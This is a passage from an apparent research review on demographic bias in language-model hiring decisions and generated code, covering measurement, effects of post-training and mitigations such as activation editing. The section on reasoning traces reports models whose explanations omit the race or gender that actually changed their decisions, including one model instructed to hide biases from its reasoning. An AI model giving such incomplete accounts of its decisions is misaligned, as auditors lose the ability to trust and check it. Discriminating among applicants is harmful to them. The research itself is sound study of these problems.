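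The same changes worked less well on other tasks. For functions that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, the rate for sex was 78% when the model could choose attributes and 36% when it first listed the requirements. Sex is correlated with income, so using it can make predictions more accurate. For functions that predict reoffending, listing the requirements first raised the rate for race from 7% to 80%. Naming the protected attribute was the only change that reduced every rate to zero, but it depends on the programmer already being alert to the problem.

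*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models don't simply use every attribute a prompt offers. The prompts asked models to write either explicit if-then rules or a machine-learning pipeline, which works out its own scoring rule from past records, and said they could use any of the listed attributes. On average, a given sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age appeared in about 59% of the if-then programs and 88% of the pipelines. But Llama 3.3 70B used 89.1% of the sensitive attributes in its pipelines and only 11.0% of irrelevant ones, such as a person's favourite colour.

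The models were therefore selecting attributes, though probably for their value in prediction, which race can have, unlike a favourite colour. The length of the list also affected how often Llama's if-then programs used sensitive attributes. On a crime data set, they did so 90% of the time when the prompt offered five other attributes, but 20% of the time when it offered 90. The rate for Llama's pipelines barely changed, from 95% to 93%.

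Real data sets often contain columns for sex and age, so a programmer who pastes in a list of columns is making much the same request. The benchmarks are therefore more realistic than the objection suggests, at least for pipelines. But a pipeline that includes race does not necessarily treat people differently by race, because the weight it gives to race depends on the records it learns from. For this reason, Bui and colleagues describe their figure as a measure of risk.

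### Testing and repairing the code

Ling and colleagues gave the model their test results and asked it to revise the program, which reduced bias by up to 90%. Rabbi and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require a set of tests. Before GPT-3.5-turbo wrote any code, another copy of the model decided which attributes the task required and prohibited the rest. Further copies then reviewed and corrected the program. Over three rounds of corrections, the bias rate fell from 48.40% to 16.91%, and most of the remaining bias involved employment status. When a team of model agents divided the programming work, giving every agent a general instruction to consider fairness raised the bias rate from 24.49% to 31.06%.

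Sun and colleagues trained a detector to flag biased reasoning traces and had a separate model rewrite them before the original model wrote its code. On the FairCoder tasks, this reduced the average bias rate of five models from 0.56 to 0.09 with almost no loss of quality. On 32 of Ling and colleagues' tasks, which included unfamiliar attributes such as religion, the rate for one model fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%. Much of the method's success may therefore be specific to the benchmark the researchers used to develop it.

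### What is known about frontier models

No published study appears to have measured bias in code written by the most capable models of late 2026. Sun and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and Rabbi and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. The newest commercial model that Bui and colleagues tested was GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of a 2025 model.

Results for small models are a poor guide to results for large ones. Liu and colleagues found more bias in larger models, and *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (2023) reports that larger models were not reliably less biased. When Bui and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter version had the lowest rate of bias. OpenAI's newer models seldom choose unlawful interview questions, possibly because of better post-training. Better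 post-training could also have reduced bias in code since these studies, but nobody has shown that it has.

These studies also leave out the programmer, who may notice a biased rule and delete it. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that researchers have focused on how common biased code is and paid less attention to the developers who must decide whether to accept it.

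### Why a bias rate is not a gap

In Rabbi and colleagues' tests, 20.93% of GPT-3.5-turbo's programs were biased by gender. When Gao and colleagues asked a version of the same model to make interview decisions, it favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. These figures don't show whether the model discriminates more when it writes code, because the first is a share of programs and the second is the difference between the shares of men and women who receive a "yes".

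Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 20 give men an extra point, 20 give women an extra point and 60 do not use sex. The bias rate is 40%, but if the programs are otherwise alike, the average gap between men and women is zero. The bias rate also does not reflect the size of the effect, because it counts every biased program equally. A rule that adds one point to a score out of 100 may change hardly any decisions, while a rule that rejects everyone over 60 changes the result for every older applicant who would otherwise have succeeded.

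To measure the gap in selection rates between groups, researchers would have to run the programs on matched pairs of realistic applicants. Chen and colleagues did most of this when they ran each function on real records. But they counted only how many people's results changed, so a function that helped 100 women and harmed 100 others would get the same count as one that harmed 200.

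## Which groups are favoured and how training produces the pattern

Most recent hiring tests have found small advantages for women and for Black applicants, but some have found the opposite, even with the same model. Researchers often attribute the newer pattern of favouring these groups to post-training. Comparisons of models before and after that stage support part of this explanation.

### Fourteen models in one hiring test

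Gao and colleagues asked every model the same yes-or-no question about similar pairs of applicants, so their results are useful for comparing which groups each model favours. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with positive values favouring White or male names and negative values favouring Black or female names. "n.s." marks gaps that were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The share of "yes" answers comes from the test of race.

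| Model | Year | "Yes" answers | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
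| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (n.s.) | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White or male names. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected for such bias and then, as methods matured, moved models back towards equality. OpenAI's small models fit this account. Their racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024 and 0.14 in 2026. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, and the two Llama models differed by almost three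 points despite coming out within months of each other. The year of release therefore explains only part of the pattern.

The test included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so it cannot show whether that model's results were typical of its year. GPT-3.5-turbo also approved almost everyone, so its racial gap in percentage points understates how strongly the names affected its decisions. It rejected Black-named applicants roughly a quarter more often than White-named ones. In log odds, the effect was about twice as large as for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in percentage points.

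Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour female names, and they take this as a sign that one change in post-training produced both effects. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation calculated from their figures is only about 0.31. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is about −0.07, so there is no evidence among the newer models that the two preferences go together.

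*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found effects in a similar direction using a different method. The researchers' software had a language model suggest details that might affect a decision, added or removed each detail, and kept those that changed decisions without appearing among the tested model's stated reasons. They applied it to seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the hiring task, all 11 gender effects that met these conditions favoured women and all 11 racial effects favoured Black applicants, by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. The 22 effects are not all independent, because several come from repeated tests of the same model with slightly different cues.

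Open-weight models have been less consistent. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi asked models to choose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", Gemma chose the woman for 87.3% of advertisements, Llama 3 for 73.2% and Qwen for 17.3%. Ministral, a model from 2024, almost always chose the man, so the preference for men did not end with the models of 2023.

### Opposite results from GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 favoured women in another test. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly drawn education, experience and skills, and names that suggested race and sex. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The table gives the differences in score from White men after adjusting for the résumé's contents. The last column shows how each group's chance of being hired would differ if an employer hired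 everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

Black women scored slightly higher than White women, but Black men scored lower than White men. These gaps nearly cancelled out, so Black applicants scored 0.074 points lower on average, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

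The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than White men.

GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores here but fewer interviews in the test by Gao and colleagues. Both experiments used names and entry-level jobs, but they differed in the form of the answer, the résumés and possibly the exact version of the model. Gaebler and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 rated women slightly higher. The evidence that models favoured men until 2023 and women afterwards comes largely from one model's answers to one question, and models' pay estimates still often favour men.

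### Before and after post-training

A more direct way to study training is to compare a post-trained model with its base model. Wang and colleagues did this for Llama, Qwen and Olmo models as part of their test of 29 models. They built résumés for 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment. A section near the top of each résumé stated the applicant's sex and race, and whether they reported a disability.

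The 20 post-trained models favoured women by 13%. They also chose Black applicants 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than non-disabled ones. All 20 favoured women and 18 favoured Black applicants, but some favoured disabled applicants while others disfavoured them. The advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations, and the penalty for disability was larger in occupations where more disabled people work.

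Ten of the post-trained models had a usable base model for comparison. The table shows the average log discrimination ratios before and after post-training. The last two columns show each ratio divided by the weight the same models gave to one year of education.

| Applicant | Base models | Post-trained models | Base, in years of education | Post-trained, in years of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
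| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Post-training made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large and the penalty for disabled applicants two and a half times as large. In a choice between two otherwise identical applicants, the woman's chance of being chosen rose from about 50.6% to 53.2%, while the disabled applicant's fell from about 49.1% to 47.8%.

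These multiples are large partly because the base models chose between applicants almost at random. The weights they gave to education, experience, grades and skills were also small, and post-training made those weights 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to the weight on a year of education, the advantages for women and Black applicants hardly changed, and the penalty for disability shrank. Much of the amplification may therefore come from the models responding more strongly to everything in the résumé, though the larger gaps still affect applicants.

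Wang and colleagues also found that the post-trained models gave women, Black applicants and disabled applicants more credit than others for the same general skills, though disabled applicants gained the least from this. But when a résumé contained no work experience, the log ratio fell from about +0.14 to +0.10 for women and from −0.07 to −0.12 for disabled applicants. These drops resemble what economists call *statistical discrimination*, in which an evaluator who lacks information about a person relies on beliefs about the person's group. Post-training strengthened both patterns.

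Comparing each model with its own base model gives good evidence that post-training as a whole changed the decisions, but it does not show which part of post-training was responsible. Each person's group was also stated explicitly, and models often respond differently when only a name suggests the group.

### Evidence from training data and internal signals

To explain why disability fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open data. They used language models to classify 110,295 conversations about safety, about 5% of Olmo 3's data for *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Disability appeared in 4.6% of these conversations, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%.

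The difference was larger in conversations about how people in each group are or should be treated. There were 22% fewer of these about disability than about gender, and 33% fewer than about race. Among conversations that argued for a group's equality, there were 34% fewer about disability than about gender, and 40% fewer than about race. The researchers suggest that this imbalance taught the model to favour women and Black applicants but not disabled ones.

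The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across three groups in a small part of one data set. The order of the groups only partly fits the explanation, because race appeared more often than gender in both narrower categories, yet women gained more than Black applicants in the hiring test. A lack of material about disability could explain why disabled applicants gained no advantage, but it does not obviously explain why their penalty grew. A stronger test would be to post-train the same base model twice, adding material about disability only once, and compare the hiring decisions of the two versions. No published study appears to have done this.

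The researchers also examined the internal states of Olmo-3-32B. They began with two applicants labelled as White men without disabilities, then changed one label on the first applicant. At each layer, or processing step, they measured whether the change moved the model's internal state towards answering "1", for the first applicant, or "2", for the second. They repeated this for 1,770 pairs of applicants and compared the post-trained model with its base model.

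By the final layer, post-training had shifted the label's effect by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black applicants and −0.083 for disabled applicants. Disability also had the least favourable average shift in Olmo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. These results show where in the processing the groups diverge, but they do not identify a cause in the training data. The final layer comes just before the answer, so its measurement nearly restates the hiring preference that the researchers wanted to explain.

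*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the smaller Olmo 3 7B after each stage of post-training, using prompts that asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations but didn't state the worker's gender. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times the base model's. They rose to 2.77 times the base model's after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 3.14 times after training on tasks with automatically checkable solutions.

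Words for women and girls outnumbered words for men and boys in the fine-tuning data by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared there mainly with men. Simple word counts therefore cannot explain the shift. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, since the base model had to continue an unfinished first-person story while the later versions received an instruction. Writing a story about an imaginary nurse or engineer also differs from choosing between applicants.

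### A new penalty for older applicants

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten mostly different open models from 2025 or later with their base models. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations that usually require a degree. The applicants' names suggested their race and sex, and their graduation years suggested an age under 35 or over 45.

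Post-training increased the callback rate for Black applicants and women by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points on average, and a few models accounted for much of this. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 chose Black applicants 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than White ones. After post-training, Gemma 3 chose Black applicants 0.2 points less often and Granite 4 chose them 1.0 point more often. Without these two models, the average shift for Black applicants was close to zero. Leaving out Nemotron Nano 3, whose gap in favour of women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points, reduced the average shift for women to 0.5 points.

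The age effect was more consistent. Post-training reduced older applicants' callback rate relative to younger applicants' by an average of 3.6 points, with relative declines in eight of the ten models. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point penalty for older applicants. Intermediate versions of Olmo suggest that the penalty arose mainly during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also most improved the model's response to qualifications.

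Graduation year was an imperfect cue for age because the researchers changed it without changing the applicant's other qualifications, so an older applicant may have seemed to have achieved less in a longer career. A model that had become better at judging qualifications might mark the older applicant down for this.

Post-training also made the models agree more often about whom to reject. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones, mainly because the models agreed more about qualifications. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

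Evidence on age conflicts. Claude 2.0 was less favourable to people over 60 in Tamkin and colleagues' tests, but *BiasLab* (2026) reports that all ten of its models leaned towards older workers in hiring. That study measured models' leanings on six workplace topics, which also included remote work and the four-day week, so its results may not apply to choices between detailed profiles.

### Biases learned from hiring feedback

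A model can also develop a preference while it is in use, if it sees the results of its earlier decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented groups in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. The model acted as a hiring consultant in a town whose residents came from four villages, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it saw a vacancy, such as doctor, childcare aide or janitor, and chose among four applicants, one from each village. It then learned whether the hire had succeeded, and earned a point if so. Every group had the same chance of success in every job.

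The models nevertheless began to reserve certain kinds of jobs for certain groups, and did so more than people who had played the same game. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more strongly. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 showed the most extreme sorting of the 15 models tested.

The model favours one group because it explores too little. Suppose every applicant has a 90% chance of success and the model happens to choose a Tufa as its first doctor. The hire will probably succeed, so the model chooses another Tufa for the next medical job, and it may never gather evidence that an Aima would have done equally well. Each decision looks sensible given the record so far, but the record contains almost nothing about the other groups.

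When the chance of success was 10%, early choices usually failed, so models had more reason to try someone else. GPT-4o then assigned jobs almost as evenly as random choice would. It sorted the groups again when the success rates were its own estimates of how many people could succeed in each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%. In a related task about where to settle refugees, information about age and education reduced sorting by ethnic group in most models, while irrelevant details such as hair colour reduced it less.

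Offering a bonus for choosing groups that had rarely held a type of job reduced the sorting most, bringing it below the level of random assignment in almost every model except Gemini. Asking the model to be fair had a smaller and less reliable effect. Wu and colleagues caution that such a bonus could reduce successful hires if groups really did differ in their chances of success, for example because of education.

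Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, observed a similar process among model agents identified only by number. Every agent had an 80% chance of success at every task. Within a single run, the agents came to associate particular individuals strongly with particular jobs, but these associations almost disappeared when the researchers averaged all the runs. The associations were stronger when an AI boss assigned tasks based on past results than when assignment was random. Because they were about individuals, they are closer to undeserved reputations than to bias against a group.

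The matched-pair tests described so far would miss such biases because they send each request separately, without a history of decisions and outcomes. An average over many runs could also miss them if different runs favoured different groups. An auditor would have to follow a system over a long series of decisions to find them.

### Is an advantage for a disadvantaged group a correction?

Under the equal-treatment view that Gao and colleagues take, a White man who loses an interview because of his name has a legitimate complaint, since he has the same qualifications as the person who got it. Title VII also protects White men from this kind of discrimination.

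Others consider the advantage against the whole labour market. Wang and colleagues take their human benchmark from an analysis of earlier experiments, in which employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones. If a model selects people for interviews and human managers make the later decisions, a small advantage at the first stage could bring the final outcome closer to equality. Someone who overcame more obstacles to earn the same qualifications may also be more able, though a model that infers this from race or sex is still judging a person by their group.

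The measured gaps do not match this defence well. Human employers in the same benchmark gave women 4% more positive responses than men, so on average a 13% preference for women adds to an existing advantage. It might offset discrimination at firms that favour men, but the models in these tests did not know how a particular firm treated women. Human employers penalised disabled applicants most, giving them 41% fewer positive responses, and the post-trained models also penalised them, though much less. An employer who wanted to correct a disadvantage would need to choose which one to correct and by how much, but these gaps change with the model and the wording of the request.

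Calling the advantage an *overcorrection* also implies that developers tried to remove a bias against a group and went too far. An, Huang and colleagues raise this possibility in VoxDev, alongside the alternative that the original training data overrepresented certain social views. The evidence from base models is mixed. Those that Wang and colleagues tested already slightly favoured women and Black applicants on average, so that test found no average bias against either group to overcorrect. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, however, Gemma 3 and Granite 4 started with a clear bias against Black applicants, and post-training brought both close to equality.

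Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only that an attribute systematically changes a model's decisions, and leave open whether the change is unfair. People who disagree about fairness can therefore accept the same measurement. The definition does not settle what an employer should do with a model that favours women, and an employer who uses the model without deciding accepts its bias.

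## What reduces the gap and what only hides it

An employer who finds a gap can tell the model to disregard the applicant's group, ask it to reason before it answers, or edit its internal state. The employer can also remove names, but other cues to the group remain. Each remedy has closed the gap in some tests. In other tests, the gap came back when the prompt changed, or persisted without any sign of it in the model's explanation.

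### Instructions against discrimination

Tamkin and colleagues tested a range of instructions on Claude 2.0, using their 70 decision questions. In one, they told the model it was "really important" that demographics not influence the decision, and in stronger versions they repeated "really" up to four times. Other prompts included a ban on affirmative action or a warning that discrimination was illegal. In "Ignore demographics", they told the model that the full profile was included because of a technical quirk and that the law did not allow it to consider protected characteristics, then asked it to imagine the profile without them. In some prompts, they asked the model to think aloud about avoiding bias before it decided.

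The legal warning and "Ignore demographics" offered the best balance. With either one, the average discrimination score across seven attributes was about 0.15. If the baseline person has a 50% probability of a "yes", a score of 0.15 means the other person has a 53.7% probability.

An instruction could also get a low discrimination score by making the model give everyone the same answer. To check for this, the researchers compared Claude's answers with and without the instruction and found a correlation of about 92%, so the model was still separating strong cases from weak ones. But a uniform shift wouldn't lower the correlation. If an instruction added 2 to the log odds of approval in every case, the correlation would be perfect, even though many refusals would have become approvals.

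Tamkin and colleagues warned that their one-paragraph descriptions might not represent longer documents such as résumés. Karvonen and Marks later included one of four instructions in every hiring prompt, but the instructions did not prevent the gaps that appeared when they added a company description or a hiring limit. The shortest instruction was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, prohibited discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups. The longest included a warning that a language model might favour one group with good intentions.

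Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models, in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. They measured the advantage for women as the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. This advantage fell from 0.383 to 0.287 in GPT-4o and from 0.310 to 0.242 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rose from 0.072 to 0.125 in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers concluded that the instruction made no meaningful difference overall.

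Instructions have also failed to prevent bias based on writing style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models graded work differently depending on its style, even though they were instructed not to penalise spelling, grammar or non-standard English. In the mortgage tests by Agarwal and colleagues, some instructions widened the gap between neighbourhoods.

Other prompt changes have worked better. A one-sentence instruction eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in mortgage approvals, and legal reminders reduced unlawful interview questions in HireWatch. For decision rules written as code, Chen and colleagues found that worked examples with explicit reasoning reduced bias for every attribute they tested. But success with one model and prompt is weak evidence that the same approach will work with another.

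### Pretending not to know

The "Ignore demographics" instruction asks a model to answer as if it had never seen the person's race or sex. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. They adapted 65 of the scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues and wrote eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They also wrote a blinded version of each, which omitted race and used "they" for the person.

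The table shows the average distance, in log odds, between a model's answers to the full and blinded versions. Zero would mean that the answers were the same.

| Instruction with the full version | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only the redacted version, shown after the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

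Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The first three instructions reduced the average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people. With the last instruction, the researchers found no significant differences between groups.

These results are compatible because distance and gap measure different things. Suppose a model's log odds of saying "yes" are 1 for the blinded version, 1 for a White applicant and 3 for a Black applicant. The gap between the applicants is 2, and their average distance from the blinded version is 1. If an instruction raises both applicants' log odds to 5, the gap disappears but the average distance from the original blinded version grows to 4. The model now treats the applicants equally but is much more lenient. Some of the instructions did make the models more likely to say "yes" overall.

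Averages also hid reversals in individual scenarios. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 in log odds without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender.

A more reliable method was to let the model consult a copy of itself that did not know the person's race or gender. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy. GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30% when told to ignore race and gender, but they almost never used it when told not to discriminate. They also left gendered pronouns in some of the prompts they sent. The researchers therefore gave them the copy's answer to a correctly redacted prompt. Both models usually adopted that answer, and neither showed a significant preference for any group.

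An employer could skip the first model and send only the redacted request. Either way, the method depends on the redaction, which is much harder for a real résumé than for a paragraph written for an experiment.

### Reasoning traces that omit the cause

Asking a model for reasons might improve its decision or let someone check it, but the improvement is inconsistent. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias in their 18 models and increased it in some. It also did not consistently narrow the gender gaps that Gerszberg and colleagues measured.

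A model's stated reasons can hide the influence of race or gender on its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined the explanations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in the settings where each had a significant gap. Using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, they found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in the test with a looser limit on interviews, where it had favoured Black and female applicants. Its decision changed with the name and pronouns for 63 résumés, but race or gender was not identified as a factor in any of the reasoning traces.

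One of these résumés described an information technology specialist with about 20 years' experience, an engineering degree and a military background. Under the name Tamika Williams, the applicant got an interview. The trace included concerns that the experience was mostly in government and that the format could be better, but described the technical skills as transferable. Under the name Todd Baker, the applicant was rejected, and the trace gave the government experience and outdated format as reasons. Each explanation seems reasonable on its own.

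Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was no demographic cause for their traces to omit. But chance can't explain the overall gap, and nothing in the traces explains it either.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, have more direct evidence because they introduced the cause themselves. They gave two Gemma 2 models hospital notes, asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and strengthened an internal feature associated with Black patients. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature associated with white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger one. The models' answers usually included the patient's race when the prompt asked for it, but their reasoning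 never gave race as a factor, and one answer cited stress and medication instead.

Models sometimes mention a protected attribute, and Arcuschin and colleagues recorded how often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, it sometimes counted the applicant's background as an advantage. In loan decisions, it noted the background and called it irrelevant, but the background may still have affected the decision.

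Training a model to reason did not make its explanations more complete in the study's one comparison. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without that training, had the same number of unmentioned biases in loan decisions.

An auditor who only reads explanations would therefore miss many gaps and could not tell which explanations were incomplete. Matched pairs reveal the gap whatever the model writes. Arcuschin and colleagues tested their version of this method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain details. The method detected 85% of the biases the model had been told to keep out of its reasoning.

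### Editing the model's activations

Instructions rely on the model to disregard what it has inferred about a person. Karvonen and Marks instead changed the information inside the model. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model represents race in a consistent way, activations for Black and White applicants should differ on average along some direction in that space.

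The researchers found this direction by running the models on the short artificial scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, not on the résumés they later used for testing. At each layer, they calculated the average activation for each group, r₁ and r₂. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation σ, so that highly variable numbers would not dominate. They then scaled the result to a length of 1:

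d = (r₁ − r₂) / σ

u = d / |d|

The dot product of an activation and u measures how far the activation lies along this direction. The neutral position b is halfway between the two group averages:

b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

When the model later reads a résumé, the edit moves each activation v along u until it reaches b:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The edit measures the activation's offset from the midpoint along the racial direction and subtracts it. The researchers found a second direction for gender and subtracted both corrections at every token and layer.

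For example, suppose the activations are two-dimensional, with an average of (5, 5) for White applicants and (2, 1) for Black applicants, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along this direction, and the midpoint b is 4.5.

In one matched pair, Emily Walsh's activation is (9, 2) and Lakisha Washington's is (6, −2). Their positions along u are 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 7 and 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × (−2) = 2. Walsh's is 2.5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2) from her activation. Washington's is 2.5 below, so the edit adds the same amount to hers. Both activations become (7.5, 0), so the model can no longer distinguish the two applicants. It can still distinguish them from the average applicant of either group, whose edited activation is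 (3.5, 3), because the edit leaves differences at right angles to u unchanged. Real matched pairs also differ in other directions, so some gap can remain.

### Remaining gaps and costs

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open-weight models that Karvonen and Marks tested. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with company descriptions and hiring limits in the prompt. The edit also worked when only a college affiliation suggested a candidate's race.

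The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, to measure the loss in general ability. The table also shows the share of applicants each model accepted in the realistic hiring setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
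| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores barely fell for two models but dropped by 3.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but this cannot fully explain the increase of 13.5 points for Gemma 3 12B. No average gap exceeded 12 points, so raising one of two equally large groups to the other's level would increase overall acceptance by at most about 6 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient in general. In the simple setting, acceptance changed by no more than 1.8 points in any model.

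### Attempts that worked less well

No published study appears to have repeated this edit on hiring decisions with models released in 2026. Related methods have had mixed results. Karvonen and Marks note that Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed about half the racial bias from two small models by erasing part of their activations, but that the method transferred poorly to differently worded prompts.

Ahsan and Wallace used a *sparse autoencoder* to find a feature associated with Black patients in a Gemma 2 model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they asked the model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Switching off the feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. In more realistic tasks based on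 patients' notes, switching off the feature did not reliably reduce bias.

Cruder edits, such as switching off individual neurons, have worked less well. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that this barely reduced stereotypes in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. The paper suggests that each neuron may represent several unrelated concepts, so switching one off removes little of the bias and damages other functions.

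These experiments used different edits, models and tasks, so they do not contradict the hiring result. But they show that finding something inside a model that corresponds to race is not enough to remove its influence.

### Equal decisions with race still represented inside

A model can also treat groups equally while still representing race internally. Gemma 3 12B approved mortgages almost equally for Black and White names, but Tripathy and Buckmann found that the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the model before almost vanishing in the final layer.

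Researchers tested whether the average difference between activations for applications with Black and White names could affect decisions. They added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names, moving them towards the Black average. At the highest multiple, 40, doing this in some middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Moving refused applications with Black names in the opposite direction rarely produced an approval. In Qwen2.5 14B, the intervention worked best on applications with Black names.

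Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing only a model's outputs is not enough. Their experiment shows that the difference a name produces inside the model can change a decision when amplified to 40 times its usual size, but a name never produces a difference that large.

The model's decisions matter more to applicants than its activations do. An internal difference is a reason to test the model with more varied prompts, since a gap that is absent in one setting may appear in another. Internal differences do not yet predict where a gap will appear. Karvonen and Marks tried to use internal signals to predict which instructions against bias would fail, but their results were inconsistent.

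### Who can edit a model

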